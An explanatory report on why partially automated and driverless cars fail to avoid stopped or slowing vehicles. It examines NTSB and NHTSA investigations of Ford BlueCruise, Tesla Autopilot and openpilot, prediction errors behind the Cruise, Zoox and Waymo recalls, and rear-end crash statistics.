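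It is unknown whether this was a cut-out, because the computer kept only two seconds of data and the NTSB could not work out when the Genesis had changed lanes. Without other traffic, the Elantra would have been visible for about 5 s at the Ford's speed and nearly 8 s at the speed limit, but the Genesis blocked some of that view.

### San Antonio: a clear view for 12 seconds

The other crash happened eight days earlier, at 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, when a Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane. The Honda's driver died. No other vehicle blocked the view of the Honda, the road was straight, dry and lit, and at least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on.

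The Ford had a line of sight to the Honda from about 1,300 ft (396 m) away, a distance it covered in about 12 s. A full stop at 1 g needed only 64 m. Gentle braking at 3 m/s² needed about 186 m, so the Ford could have held its speed for six seconds after the Honda came into view, then braked at that rate and still stopped in time.

A Chevrolet driver changed lanes to avoid the same Honda, then saw the collision in her mirror. She estimated that 5 to 15 s passed between the two events. From her account and the Ford driver's, the NTSB concluded that the Ford was not directly behind her, and it ruled out a cut-out.

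There is much less evidence about the sensors in this crash than in the Philadelphia one. The BlueCruise computer stored nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power was the reason, but police video showed the car's hazard lights flashing afterwards, and investigators never found the cause. Data from other modules show that emergency braking was on but did not activate. No record shows whether the radar or the camera ever detected the Honda.

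### The 65 mph rule

One design choice applied in both crashes. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for a stationary vehicle, even one that the sensors have detected. Ford counts a vehicle as stationary only if the sensors have never registered it as moving, so the rule covers a car that broke down a minute before the Ford arrived but not a lead vehicle that brakes to a halt while the Ford is tracking it.

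The outcome therefore depends on tracking. A stopped vehicle that comes into view when the car ahead leaves the lane has no history of movement, so it is classified as stationary. The same could happen to a vehicle that braked to a halt in view if the tracker lost it and then started a new track.

Both Fords were travelling above 65 mph, so their cruise control would not have braked even with perfect detection, leaving only automatic emergency braking or the driver to do so. Ford's owner's manual lists emergency braking as working for moving and stationary vehicles up to the car's top speed, with a caution about poor visibility. But Ford's representatives told the NTSB that they would not expect current radar-and-camera systems to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake in conditions like these, at high speed and at night.

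Ford gave two reasons for the rule. The software can mistake signs, overpasses and bridge abutments for stopped vehicles, and sudden, unnecessary braking affects the traffic around the car. Ford added that the software is more likely to pick the wrong target at longer distances, and that a faster car has to pick its target from further away. The company considers its balance to be in line with the rest of the industry.

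### Why radar confuses a stopped car with a bridge

Radar is good at finding moving vehicles because it measures closing speed directly. A car traveling at 71 mph closes at 22 mph on a vehicle moving at 49 mph, and at 71 mph on every fixed object straight ahead. This difference makes the moving vehicle stand out from its surroundings, but a stopped car doesn't stand out because it has the same closing speed as the sign beside it and the bridge beyond it.

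The software then has to use position to tell a stopped vehicle in the lane from other stationary objects, and position is radar's weak point. Suppose a radar can separate two objects only if they are at least 4 degrees apart. At 67 m, the distance a car needs to stop gently from 45 mph, 4 degrees spans 4.7 m, a little more than one lane. At 186 m, the distance for a gentle stop from 75 mph, it spans 13 m, more than three lanes. A car on the hard shoulder can then look the same as a car in the lane ahead. Many car radars also measure height poorly or not at all, so an overpass can look like an object on the road.

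Movement is a simple way to tell vehicles from signs and bridges, which never move. A system that brakes only for objects it has seen moving avoids nearly all false alarms from roadside objects, but it also ignores every vehicle that stopped before coming into range.

A camera can supply the missing information because its images show whether an object is a car or a bridge, but the system then depends on the camera even in the conditions where the camera is weakest. In Philadelphia, the radar probably detected the Elantra first, but the detection had little effect without confirmation from the camera. The NTSB notes that manufacturers may delay or prevent emergency braking for a stationary object that only the radar has detected. The Mobileye voting scheme described earlier has the same weakness.

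### Missed braking against false braking

Cars pass far more signs, bridges and barriers than stopped vehicles in their lane. Suppose, for illustration, that a car passes 20,000 of these fixed objects for every stopped vehicle. If the software mistakes one fixed object in 1,000 for a vehicle, the car brakes needlessly 20 times for each time it brakes for a real one. To cut that to one needless stop for each necessary one, the error rate has to fall to one in 20,000.

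Designers can reduce false braking in several ways, each with a drawback. They can require a second sensor to agree, but the car then misses vehicles that only one sensor detects. They can wait for more readings, but at 71 mph the car travels about 3 m every tenth of a second. Or they can ignore all objects never detected moving when the car is above some speed, as Ford did. Ford also required less certainty for a warning than for hard braking, because a false chime does less harm than a false emergency stop. It allowed warnings based on radar alone, but only for moving objects.

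Ford is right to worry about false braking and to be cautious about braking for uncertain targets at long range, but that does not justify letting the car travel at speeds where this caution disables its response to stopped vehicles. BlueCruise allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph and hands-on driving at up to 113 mph. By capping the speed at 65 mph, Ford could have kept the cruise control's response to stopped vehicles without changing its threshold for false alarms, though the product would have been slower and less attractive.

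The NTSB asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines that set maximum speeds for partial automation according to what the whole system can do. It also pointed out that the owner's manual warned of cruise control's limits in general terms without mentioning the 65 mph rule. A driver who had seen the car slow for traffic, including traffic coming to a halt, might have no reason to expect it to ignore a car that had already stopped.

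Lower speed helps even without better software. From 45 mph, a stop at 1 g takes about 25 m including the brake delay, less than half the distance needed from 71 mph. The NTSB concluded that the systems would have been more likely to warn the Philadelphia driver sooner, or to reduce the impact, if the car had been travelling at the speed limit. It also calculated that the San Antonio car would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph if it had started braking from 74 mph when it was 146 ft away. According to a study of US crash data that the agency cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76 per cent at 74 mph and below 1 per cent at 39 mph.

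### What the investigators concluded about the drivers

BlueCruise is partial automation, so the driver was supposed to handle whatever the system missed. The San Antonio driver was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. He looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds he looked at the road for about one second, in three glances of 0.4 s or less. He told police he "saw a black thing, and that's about all."

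Ford's driver-monitoring camera issued two alerts in that half minute, the second 8 s before impact, and then classified the driver as attentive. The system gave an alert after five continuous seconds of looking away, and a forward glance of only 0.2 s could reset the timer. The driver's glances at the road prevented another alert but were too brief for the driver to notice a stopped car.

The Philadelphia driver's eyes pointed forward throughout the last five seconds before the crash. A picture from the monitoring camera shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators held a phone in the same position in another Mach-E, the camera recorded a driver looking at the phone as looking at the road. The NTSB estimated from a hospital blood test that her blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL at the time of the crash, above the legal limit of 0.08.

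The official probable causes put the drivers first, but they treat the two systems differently:

| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Probable cause | The driver did not respond because of distraction, which stemmed from overreliance on the automation | The driver did not respond because of alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, probably by a phone, which stemmed from overreliance on and misuse of the automation |
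| Contributing: the car | The system, including emergency braking, could not detect and respond to the stopped vehicle | Ford's poor integration of speed management allowed excessive speed, including in a work zone |
| Contributing: other | The Honda's position in the lane, possibly because its driver was drunk | The driver was about 27 mph over the limit |

The NTSB named the detection failure as a contributing factor only in the San Antonio crash. In both crashes, it judged that the combination of a stationary vehicle, highway speed and darkness was probably beyond what Ford's collision-avoidance systems could handle at the time, though the new federal braking standard covers such conditions. The NTSB did not test that limit itself, and relied on Ford's account and the speeds used in existing test programmes. It did not include the 65 mph rule in the probable cause of either crash.

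Putting the drivers first fits their legal role but leaves open how good the design was. The same report cites decades of research showing that people are bad at monitoring automation, and the NTSB's chairwoman called for stronger standards when the findings came out. A system that cannot respond to stopped vehicles when travelling above 65 mph relies on the driver to handle a rare event that people learn not to expect on long, uneventful drives. The NTSB also asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running, although neither driver had switched it off.

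### Culver City: a cut-out at low speed

The 65 mph rule can't explain every such crash. On 22 January 2018, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation, hit a fire truck parked across the carpool lane of Interstate 405 in Culver City, California. The truck had its emergency lights on while its crew attended an earlier crash. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB published its report in 2019.

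The Tesla was following another vehicle at about 21 mph, with its cruise speed set to 80 mph. Three to four seconds before the crash, the lead vehicle moved right to go around the truck. The cruise control no longer had a vehicle to follow, so it accelerated the car towards the set speed. The car detected a stationary object and gave a warning only about half a second before impact. Emergency braking did not activate, and the car hit the truck at about 31 mph.

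Assuming the Tesla sped up steadily, it had between 35 and 45 m of clear road when the lead vehicle moved away. Stopping from 21 mph at 6 m/s² takes only about 7 m. Unlike the Philadelphia Ford, the Tesla had plenty of room to stop, but it sped up instead. Adaptive cruise control can therefore make a cut-out worse than late braking alone would, because it responds to losing the lead vehicle as it would to an empty road, unless the software has already detected and accepted the stopped vehicle beyond.

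The NTSB attributed the crash to the driver's inattention and overreliance on Autopilot, and to a design that allowed the driver to disengage from driving. Driver inattention or distraction has been part of the probable cause in every partial-automation crash the agency has investigated, according to its BlueCruise report.

### NHTSA's Tesla investigations

In August 2021, NHTSA opened an investigation into Teslas that had hit stationary emergency vehicles. *Tesla autopilot crash emergency vehicle probe nhtsa* reported that the agency had logged 11 such crashes since 2018, with 17 injuries and one death. Most happened after dark, at scenes marked with warning lights, flares, cones or an illuminated arrow board. When NHTSA widened the investigation in June 2022, it said that drivers could have seen the emergency vehicles in most of the crashes, according to *Tesla autopilot nhtsa crash investigation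 emergency vehicle*.

Tesla recalled more than two million vehicles in December 2023 to strengthen its driver warnings. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, after examining 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023. *Tesla autopilot fsd nhtsa investigation report crash death* reports that 29 people died in total and that in some of the crashes another vehicle had hit the Tesla. In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle in its path. The agency found that drivers "were not sufficiently engaged in the driving task" and that Tesla's technology did not do enough to keep them engaged.

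The finding and the recall both concerned driver supervision. Neither required Tesla to show that its cars could detect stopped vehicles more reliably. Better warnings may well prevent some of these crashes, because many of the hazards were visible for several seconds, but they don't improve the cars' ability to detect stopped vehicles.

NHTSA immediately opened a second investigation into whether the recall had worked. By May 2024 it had identified at least 20 crashes of recalled Teslas with Autopilot engaged and had asked the company for more information, according to *Tesla autopilot nhtsa recall crash data request*. At that point, the agency had not determined whether the recall had worked. The crashes show that the recall did not end the problem, but we can't tell whether the crash rate fell without knowing how far the cars were driven before and after it.

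The agency also opened a preliminary evaluation of Ford's BlueCruise in April 2024 and later upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the stage at which it can move towards a recall. NHTSA's notice lists four crashes, including the two fatal ones in San Antonio and Philadelphia, which killed three people in all.

Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla filed 2,439 reports of crashes involving partial automation, about 85 per cent of all those NHTSA received, and Ford filed 35. These totals are not a fair comparison because the companies learn of crashes in different ways. Most of Tesla's reports began with data its cars sent automatically, whereas Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from the driver's post on an internet forum and of the Philadelphia crash from investigators. The NTSB concluded that the federal database probably misses many crashes.

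### openpilot: what is established and what is alleged

The newest investigation concerns an aftermarket device sold by the US company comma.ai. It has cameras and a computer, mounts on the windscreen and plugs into an ordinary car. Its open-source software, openpilot, steers and can control speed while the driver supervises. On 21 September 2026 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE26007) of three generations of the device and of openpilot. *NHTSA Investigates Comma AI Openpilot After Fatal Crashes* (Castillo, 2026) describes five crashes in which cars fitted with the device hit a stationary or slow-moving vehicle ahead. The crashes killed three people and injured eleven others. Carscoops' *NHTSA Is Probing An Aftermarket Self-Driving Device After Three Deaths* gives 14 injuries because it counts the three deaths among them.

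NHTSA suspects that openpilot did not adequately detect or respond to the other vehicles, but it has not established that openpilot caused the recorded crashes and deaths. A preliminary evaluation is the first stage of an investigation, and the agency does not make defect findings at that stage.

Three facts are still unknown. The first is whether openpilot was in control. NHTSA describes the devices as "powered on or engaged", and *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), from the Chinese trade outlet 汽车商业评论, points out that a device can be powered on without controlling the car. The second is which system was responsible for braking. On some models openpilot controls both steering and speed, but on others it only keeps the car in its lane, and the manufacturer's adaptive cruise control follows the vehicle ahead and brakes. The third is whose version of openpilot was running, because anyone can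 modify the software and install the result.

The third question matters in the one fatal crash with public details. In February 2026, a Toyota RAV4 hit an empty police car in Ascension Parish, Louisiana, killing two passengers in the Toyota's back seat. The police car was blocking the left lane with its warning lights on while officers dealt with another crash. IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch's reporting, reports that the RAV4 was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot modified by outside developers. The crash police described is probably the one in NHTSA's case, but this is unconfirmed. The other fatal crash has not been publicly identified.

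When the investigation became public, neither comma.ai nor its founder, George Hotz, who stepped back from daily work at the company in 2022, had replied to TechCrunch's request for comment. IT之家 reports that the company's website already listed unmoving vehicles in the same lane among the things that can affect openpilot's cruise control, and included a warning to drivers to be ready to take over at any moment.

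According to the website, openpilot also deliberately limits how hard it brakes, which makes it harder to stop in time for a stationary vehicle even when detection works. If the limit were 3 m/s², a car travelling at 70 mph would need about 163 m to stop, compared with about 50 m at 1 g. Such a limit makes false braking gentler for the vehicle behind, but the system must then recognise a stopped vehicle more than 100 m earlier, at distances where a car's sensors are least reliable.

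## How does a wrong prediction make the car brake too late?

A car can detect the vehicle ahead and track it accurately but still hit it, because the planner also relies on a forecast of that vehicle's motion, which can be wrong.

In the earlier example, two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, 25 m apart. Half a second after the lead vehicle starts braking at 6 m/s², it is moving at 17 m/s. Even if the tracker estimates that speed exactly, a forecast of steady speed puts the lead vehicle 51 m further along the road in three seconds' time, but it actually stops after 24 m. The 27 m error is larger than the gap between the cars, and it comes entirely from the prediction.

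### From one track to several paths

Modern predictors are neural networks that learn from recorded traffic. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch et al., 2025) compares predictors that take the last second of a vehicle's track, the tracks of its neighbours and a map of the road within 100 m. Each predictor produces six possible paths for the next six seconds. Each path has a probability and, for every tenth of a second, a most likely position with a spread around it.

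A single predicted path would often be useless. If a vehicle nearing a junction is equally likely to stop or drive on, the average of the two is rolling through at half speed, which hardly any driver does.

The simplest planners keep only the most probable path and replan many times a second to make up for mistakes. Bouzidi and colleagues note that engineers like this method because it is simple and quick to compute. However, *CoPlanner* (2025) points out that it commits the car to one future. Part of Autoware, an open-source driving system, uses this method. According to its *Obstacle Cruise* documentation, a vehicle outside the ego vehicle's path counts as something to slow for only if its highest-confidence predicted path crosses the ego vehicle's. If the predictor gave a car a 55 per cent chance of staying in its lane and a 45 per cent chance of cutting in, that car would not count. Under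 a separate rule, Autoware can yield to a moving car in the next lane when a stopped vehicle blocks that car's way.

Other planners use the probabilities. Some multiply the harm of each possible collision by its probability and add the results to the plan's penalty score. Others reject any plan whose total chance of collision exceeds a limit.

Contingency planners prepare for several predicted futures at once. The planner in *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) computes a tree of plans, with one branch for each future it considers. It makes the branches share the same steering and braking up to a chosen moment, so until then the car follows a plan that is safe in all of those futures. *CogDrive* (2025) similarly pairs a short emergency path, safe under every forecast, with a longer one for normal driving. Behind a slowing vehicle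 that might turn off or stop, such a planner brakes early enough that the car can still stop fully, and speeds up again if the road clears.

Bouzidi and colleagues tested both approaches in 50 simulated scenes, such as merges and pedestrian crossings, where the ego vehicle had to interact with other road users. The planner that used only the most probable path collided in 10 to 18 per cent of scenes, depending on the predictor, and the contingency planner in 2 to 8 per cent. Much of that gap comes from differences between the planners other than how many paths they consider. When the researchers supplied the true future movements, which left only one path to plan for, the planners still collided in 12 and 2 per cent of scenes respectively. The contingency planner also drove 0.5 to 1.5 m/s slower on average. With only 50 scenes, each collision changes a result by two percentage points.

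### Three ways a forecast can fail

A planner that keeps only the most likely path can brake too late when that path is wrong. Suppose the predictor gives a 70 per cent chance that the lead vehicle will slow briefly and turn off, 25 per cent that it will stop, and 5 per cent that it will carry on. The planner ignores the possible stop and brakes gently. In the running example, say the ego vehicle holds its speed for half a second, brakes at 2 m/s² until two seconds after the lead vehicle began braking, and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the lead vehicle brakes to a halt, the ego vehicle would need another 3.5 m to stop, and hits the lead vehicle at about 6.5 m/s (14 mph).

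A planner that considers every path another vehicle might take can still brake too late if the predictor gives the actual path too low a probability. Suppose a planner accepts any plan with a collision risk below 1 per cent, and vehicles in a certain situation stop abruptly one time in 20. If the predictor puts the chance of a stop at 0.5 per cent, the planner can keep its speed and calculate a risk within its limit, although the real risk is ten times as high.

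*Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) tested this effect on a simulated robot moving among pedestrians. In one scenario with overconfident forecasts, the planner's average predicted risk of collision was below 0.1 per cent, yet collisions happened. A score that rises when events that were given low odds occur was more than 1.04, against 0.13 with underconfident forecasts. Underconfidence also causes problems, because a robot may barely move if every route is rated too risky, and a car in the same position would brake unnecessarily. A robot among pedestrians has far shorter stopping distances than a car in traffic, so the test supports the mechanism but gives little evidence of how often it occurs on roads.

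The forecast can also be slow to update when the vehicle changes what it is doing. If a predictor uses one second of history, then 0.3 s after the lead vehicle starts braking, most of that history still shows steady driving. A strong assumption about what the vehicle is doing can delay the update further. This delay adds to the tracker's lag.

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, found signs of late prediction inside neural networks that drive without a separate prediction stage. They trained one network to imitate recorded driving and another by trial and error in simulation. They then applied simple classifiers to each network's internal signals to read where it predicted surrounding vehicles would be one to four seconds later. Before a simulated collision, the signal for the area around the self-driving car stayed weak and spread out until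 the last second, when it rose sharply. The trial-and-error network crashed so rarely that its result is based on few cases. A car travelling at 20 m/s that starts braking at 6 m/s² when it is one second away from a stationary vehicle still hits it at about 13 m/s (28 mph).

The researchers also altered the internal forecast in these two networks and in a third that predicts the movements of many vehicles together. The planned path changed in 113 of 181 cases, often to a safer one. This suggests that an earlier or better forecast would have prevented some collisions. But only 34 of the cases involved correcting a mistaken forecast. In the rest, the researchers made up a conflict to see whether the plan would react. The changes also appeared only in the plan that the classifiers read out, and the simulated cars did not drive the changed paths.

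Forecasts can also change too easily. When two paths have nearly equal probabilities, small changes in the input can change which one ranks higher from one moment to the next. In the tests by Bouzidi and colleagues, the single-path planner had its lowest overall driving scores with the least stable predictors, and it drove jerkily as it replanned. A car with this fault could start to brake behind a lead vehicle, ease off and start again, losing distance each time.

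### Cruise: a bus with its front out of sight

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi unit, hit the back of a San Francisco city bus at about 10 mph. Nobody was hurt. The bus was articulated, with two sections connected by a flexible joint.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), a defect report filed with NHTSA, describes how the bus pulled out from a stop ahead of the car. The software perceived both sections of the bus, but the rear section completely hid the front one as the bus moved into the car's lane. The bus then slowed down within a few seconds. The software still predicted that the front section would keep moving with the traffic and that the rear section would follow it, even though the rear section was in full view and slowing just ahead of the car.

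Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* explains that the software had seen the front section of the bus earlier and recognised that the bus could bend. It therefore modelled the bus as connected sections and predicted that the rear would follow the front's path. This is a sensible way to predict a bus going round a corner, but once the front was out of sight, the software let its guess about the front's movement override the measured movement of the rear. This was wrong because the joint bends but hardly stretches, so if the rear of a bus on a straight road is slowing, the front must be slowing too.

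In this case, the forecast did not change when the bus moved differently than predicted, and the error began with an assumption about the shape of the bus. The car braked too late. Cruise published neither the car's starting speed nor its gap to the bus, but the impact speed allows a rough estimate of how much more road the car needed. If the bus was stationary and the car was braking at 6 m/s², another 1.7 m would have prevented the collision, a distance that a car travelling at 20 mph covers in about 0.2 s.

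Cruise traced the fault to a software release of 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the crash. It installed new software on every affected vehicle on 25 March, two days after the crash, and decided on 29 March to file a recall. The filing, dated 3 April, covers 300 driving systems, all those running the affected versions. The recall put the defect on the public record, but Cruise had already updated the cars, and there were no customers to notify because Cruise and General Motors owned every car. Cruise said its tests indicated that this specific problem would not recur, though neither account covers how the new software predicts the movement of an articulated vehicle.

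Cruise also said that its cars had driven more than a million driverless miles without another collision of this kind, and that simulations showed such collisions were very unlikely even under similar conditions. The mileage is weaker evidence than it sounds because it includes driving from before the January release. The simulations are more direct evidence of the risk, but Cruise gave no figures for them.

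### Zoox: a car that stopped instead of pulling out

On 8 April 2025, an unoccupied Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car approaching from the side in Las Vegas. According to Zoox's statement, quoted in *Zoox issues software recall following Las Vegas incident* (James, 2025), the robotaxi slowed and steered right because its software expected the car to proceed. Instead, the car stopped and stayed in the shoulder lane. The robotaxi braked hard but could not avoid contact. Both vehicles had minor damage, and no one was injured.

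Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) gives the cause as an "inaccurately confident prediction". When a Zoox vehicle is travelling above 40 mph and another vehicle pulls slowly out of a driveway at right angles and then stops, the software may predict with too much confidence that the other vehicle will continue into the lane. The Zoox vehicle may then plan its path around that prediction and be unable to respond in time when the other vehicle stays stopped.

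The two accounts differ on how the car approached. The statement describes it as "quickly approaching" the lane, but the filing describes a vehicle that encroaches gradually, and NHTSA's *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2025) also refers to a slow approach. It is reasonable to predict that a fast car will keep going, and a reasonable prediction would not be a defect by itself. A creeping car can stop almost at once, so high confidence that it will pull out is much harder to defend. The filing, which is the formal description of the defect, supports this less favourable reading.

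Zoox paused all its driverless vehicles after the crash. On 10 April it concluded from simulation and analysis that the problem arose only above 40 mph, and resumed driverless service in areas with lower maximum speeds. On 16 and 17 April it released new software to all its vehicles on public roads. The recall covers 270 vehicles, including test cars with a driver on board.

The same error can happen with a lead vehicle. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 18 m/s (40 mph), 30 m behind a car that has slowed almost to a stop to turn into a driveway. The forecast gives a high probability that the car will clear the lane, so the ego vehicle brakes at only 2 m/s² for one second. But a pedestrian is crossing the driveway, and the car stops 3 m further on with its rear still in the lane. If the ego vehicle then brakes at 6 m/s², it hits the car at about 8 m/s (18 mph). Had it braked at 6 m/s²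 from the start, it would have stopped 6 m behind the car.

At 11 m/s (25 mph), the same second of gentle slowing does no harm, because the ego vehicle then stops within 17 m. This may be why Zoox found the fault only at higher speeds, since at low speed there is usually time to correct a wrong forecast. But the filing does not explain the 40 mph threshold, and the predictor may behave differently at different speeds.

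### Waymo: two cars and one pickup

On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck pulling a pickup backwards was driving straight along the shared turn lane in the middle of the road. The pickup stuck out at an angle into the travel lane to its right. A Waymo car came up from behind in that lane and struck the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither Waymo had a rider, both collisions were at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

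A vehicle usually travels in the direction it is pointing, because tyres roll forwards and resist sliding sideways. The simplest predictors rely on this. One that Bouzidi and colleagues tested projects a vehicle forward along its heading at its present speed. The towed pickup, however, travelled straight down the road while pointing in a different direction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes this to the sharply turned wheels on the towed vehicle's rearmost axle, which kept it at an angle to the truck.

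Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the wrong forecast of the pickup's motion to this lasting mismatch in orientation. Waymo has not said what path the software predicted. As an illustration, a vehicle moving at 10 m/s and pointing 15 degrees away from the road's direction would be about 5 m to the side after two seconds if it followed its heading. That is more than a lane's width, so a planner would treat the lane as about to clear. A predictor that relied on the pickup's movement over the previous few seconds would not have forecast this sideways movement.

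The second collision shows a risk particular to fleets. Two human drivers might well have handled the pickup differently, but both Waymo cars ran software with the same fault, and the few minutes between the collisions were too short to correct it. Waymo began installing a fix on 20 December and finished on 12 January 2024. In February it recalled the earlier software on 444 vehicles, all of which it owned and had already updated.

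### What a check without forecasts would have caught

Some cars have a second layer of software that checks the planned path against nearby obstacles and can override the planner. This check can use each obstacle's distance, speed and stopping distance without predicting its driver's intentions. Mobileye's safe-distance formula works this way, and Autoware applies a version of it to the vehicle ahead. NVIDIA's *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* describes another such layer, which can be added to any driving software.

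| Crash | What the forecast got wrong | What the sensors could measure | What the check would probably have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 2023 | Shape: the visible rear section had to follow a hidden front section | The rear section slowing close ahead | The shrinking gap to the rear section |
| Zoox, 2025 | Intention: the other car would pull out | A car moving slowly enough to stop almost at once | A planned path too close to where the other car could stop |
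| Waymo, 2023 | Link between heading and motion: the pickup would go where it pointed | A pickup moving along the road, partly in the lane | The overlap between the pickup and the car's path |

The Cruise crash is the strongest case for a check of this kind. The rear of the bus was in the car's lane, in view and slowing, and the check could have worked without identifying it as a bus. By the estimate above, responding only about 0.2 s earlier might have prevented the collision. A check that used the planner's forecast of linked sections would have failed too, so the check's independence from that forecast matters more than its formula.

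To work in Phoenix, the check would have needed the pickup's outline at its true angle and its measured direction of travel. Many trackers assume that vehicles move along their heading, and a check that relied on such a tracker could have made the same error. The low relative speeds would have helped, because the car needed to slow only slightly to avoid contact.

The Zoox crash is harder to judge. A car creeping at 2 m/s and able to brake at 4 m/s² can stop within half a metre, so a check could have treated the space just in front of it as occupied and rejected a path through it. But the check would have had to act while the robotaxi still had room, and Zoox has not published the distances. An emergency override that waited until a collision was imminent would have done little more than the hard braking that took place.

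Zoox describes a check of this sort in its safety framework, which CleanTechnica reprinted as *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026). An extra layer with its own perception and algorithms judges whether the planned path is safe and can intervene if it isn't. Zoox does not mention this layer in its accounts of the 2025 crash, so it is unclear whether the layer was running then or whether it failed to act in time.

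Cars often creep forward at driveways, and nearly all of them wait. A car that ignored forecasts and braked hard for each one that could conceivably enter its lane would repeatedly surprise the driver behind. A wrong forecast can also make a car brake hard for no reason. In San Francisco on 28 April 2024, a motorcycle weaving through traffic came up quickly behind a Zoox test vehicle. Zoox reported to NHTSA that its software wrongly predicted a collision and braked unnecessarily hard, and that the motorcycle ran into the back of the test vehicle.

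## Who hits whom, and do sudden stops cause some of the crashes?

When a driverless car is in a rear-end crash, the other vehicle has nearly always run into it, as the motorcyclist in San Francisco ran into the Zoox car. Partially automated cars seem to hit the vehicle ahead much more often, but the records on them are far poorer.

Most of the evidence comes from crash reports that NHTSA has required since June 2021. Companies must report crashes in which the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Until June 2025, operators of driverless systems had to report almost any contact. Makers of partial automation had to report only severe crashes, as *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) points out. Neither group has to report mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone.

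### Driverless systems: mostly hit from behind

In *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, written for NHTSA, Wiacek (2026) sorted the crash reports on driverless systems from July 2021 to June 2025, including those on test cars with a safety driver. The automated car was in front in 97 per cent of the 446 rear-end crashes and ran into the vehicle ahead in 12. Nobody was at the wheel in six of those 12, and a safety driver had deliberately taken over before the impact in the other six.

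*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared such reports with a national sample of human crashes, counting only crashes with an evident injury, a towed vehicle or an airbag deployment. Among human drivers, the two roles are equally common, because every two-car rear-end crash has one striking car and one struck car. Driverless cars hit another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them, a ratio of 0.12 with a 95 per cent interval from 0.05 to 0.23. Without Waymo, the largest operator, the ratio was 0.14, but the interval was wider, from zero to 0.45.

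Jang used coded damage locations to determine which vehicle hit the other, because operators write the descriptions of their own crashes. A language model that read only the descriptions recognised 7 of the 26 crashes in which the automated car was the striking vehicle according to the damage codes.

A ratio doesn't show how often either kind of crash happens per mile. Only Waymo publishes enough mileage to calculate those rates. For *Rise of the machines* (2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the reports on Waymo's driverless cars and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They compared these with police-reported crashes in the same urban areas and years, leaving out freeways. Waymo's own published comparison covers more miles but doesn't separate crashes in which its cars hit another vehicle from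 those in which they were hit.

| Rear-end crashes | Driverless miles | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo hit another vehicle (Teoh and colleagues) | 50 million, 2021–2024 | 2 | About 22 |
| Another vehicle hit Waymo (Teoh and colleagues) | 50 million, 2021–2024 | 13 | About 22 |
| Either, with an injury (Waymo) | 271 million, to June 2026 | 88 | 169 |
| Either, with an airbag deployment (Waymo) | 271 million, to June 2026 | 34 | 57 |

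The first row is strong evidence that Waymo's cars rarely run into the vehicle ahead. The second row is weaker evidence because, although Waymo's rate was 40 per cent lower than the human rate, the 95 per cent interval runs from 65 per cent lower to 3 per cent higher.

Waymo's larger totals suggest that the true difference in the second row is small. In about 85 of the 169 human crashes, or half, another vehicle should have hit the human driver's car from behind. If Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead as rarely as Teoh and colleagues found, they were the ones hit in about 76 of their 88 injury crashes, which is only a tenth below the human figure. The same calculation for airbag crashes gives about 29 for Waymo and 28 for human drivers. The estimate is rough because some crashes involve chains of several cars, but it implies that nearly all of Waymo's advantage in rear-end crashes comes from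 hitting the vehicle ahead less often, and that other drivers run into its cars about as often as into anyone else's.

The comparison has other weak points. Waymo's human benchmark covers surface streets in the same counties, weighted towards the areas where its cars drive most. Waymo raises the injury benchmark to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people never report to the police, but it makes no such correction for airbags. Nearly half the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues kept were empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers. The results cover only Waymo, not other companies.

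Recent crashes fit the estimate. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light in 24 of these, moving in 13, yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle in 6, stopped for a passenger in 4, and standing in a line of stopped cars in 1.

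Earlier studies were much less favourable to automated cars. One, cited in *Characteristics of Rear-End Collisions* (Huang, Wen and He, 2023), found that other vehicles ran into automated test cars 4.8 times as often as into human-driven ones. It used an earlier generation of cars and recordings of everyday driving, which include minor bumps that police records miss. Some of the change since then is probably real improvement, but the two kinds of data can't be compared directly.

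### Partial automation: reports without rates

Partial automation has no equivalent of Waymo's mileage tables. Most of the crash reports come from Tesla, whose cars send crash data automatically, so totals for partial automation mostly count Tesla crashes. NHTSA warns that manufacturers differ widely in how their cars record and send data, and that many cars can record little about whether the system was on. The NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* attributes these problems to the lack of federal rules on what such cars must record.

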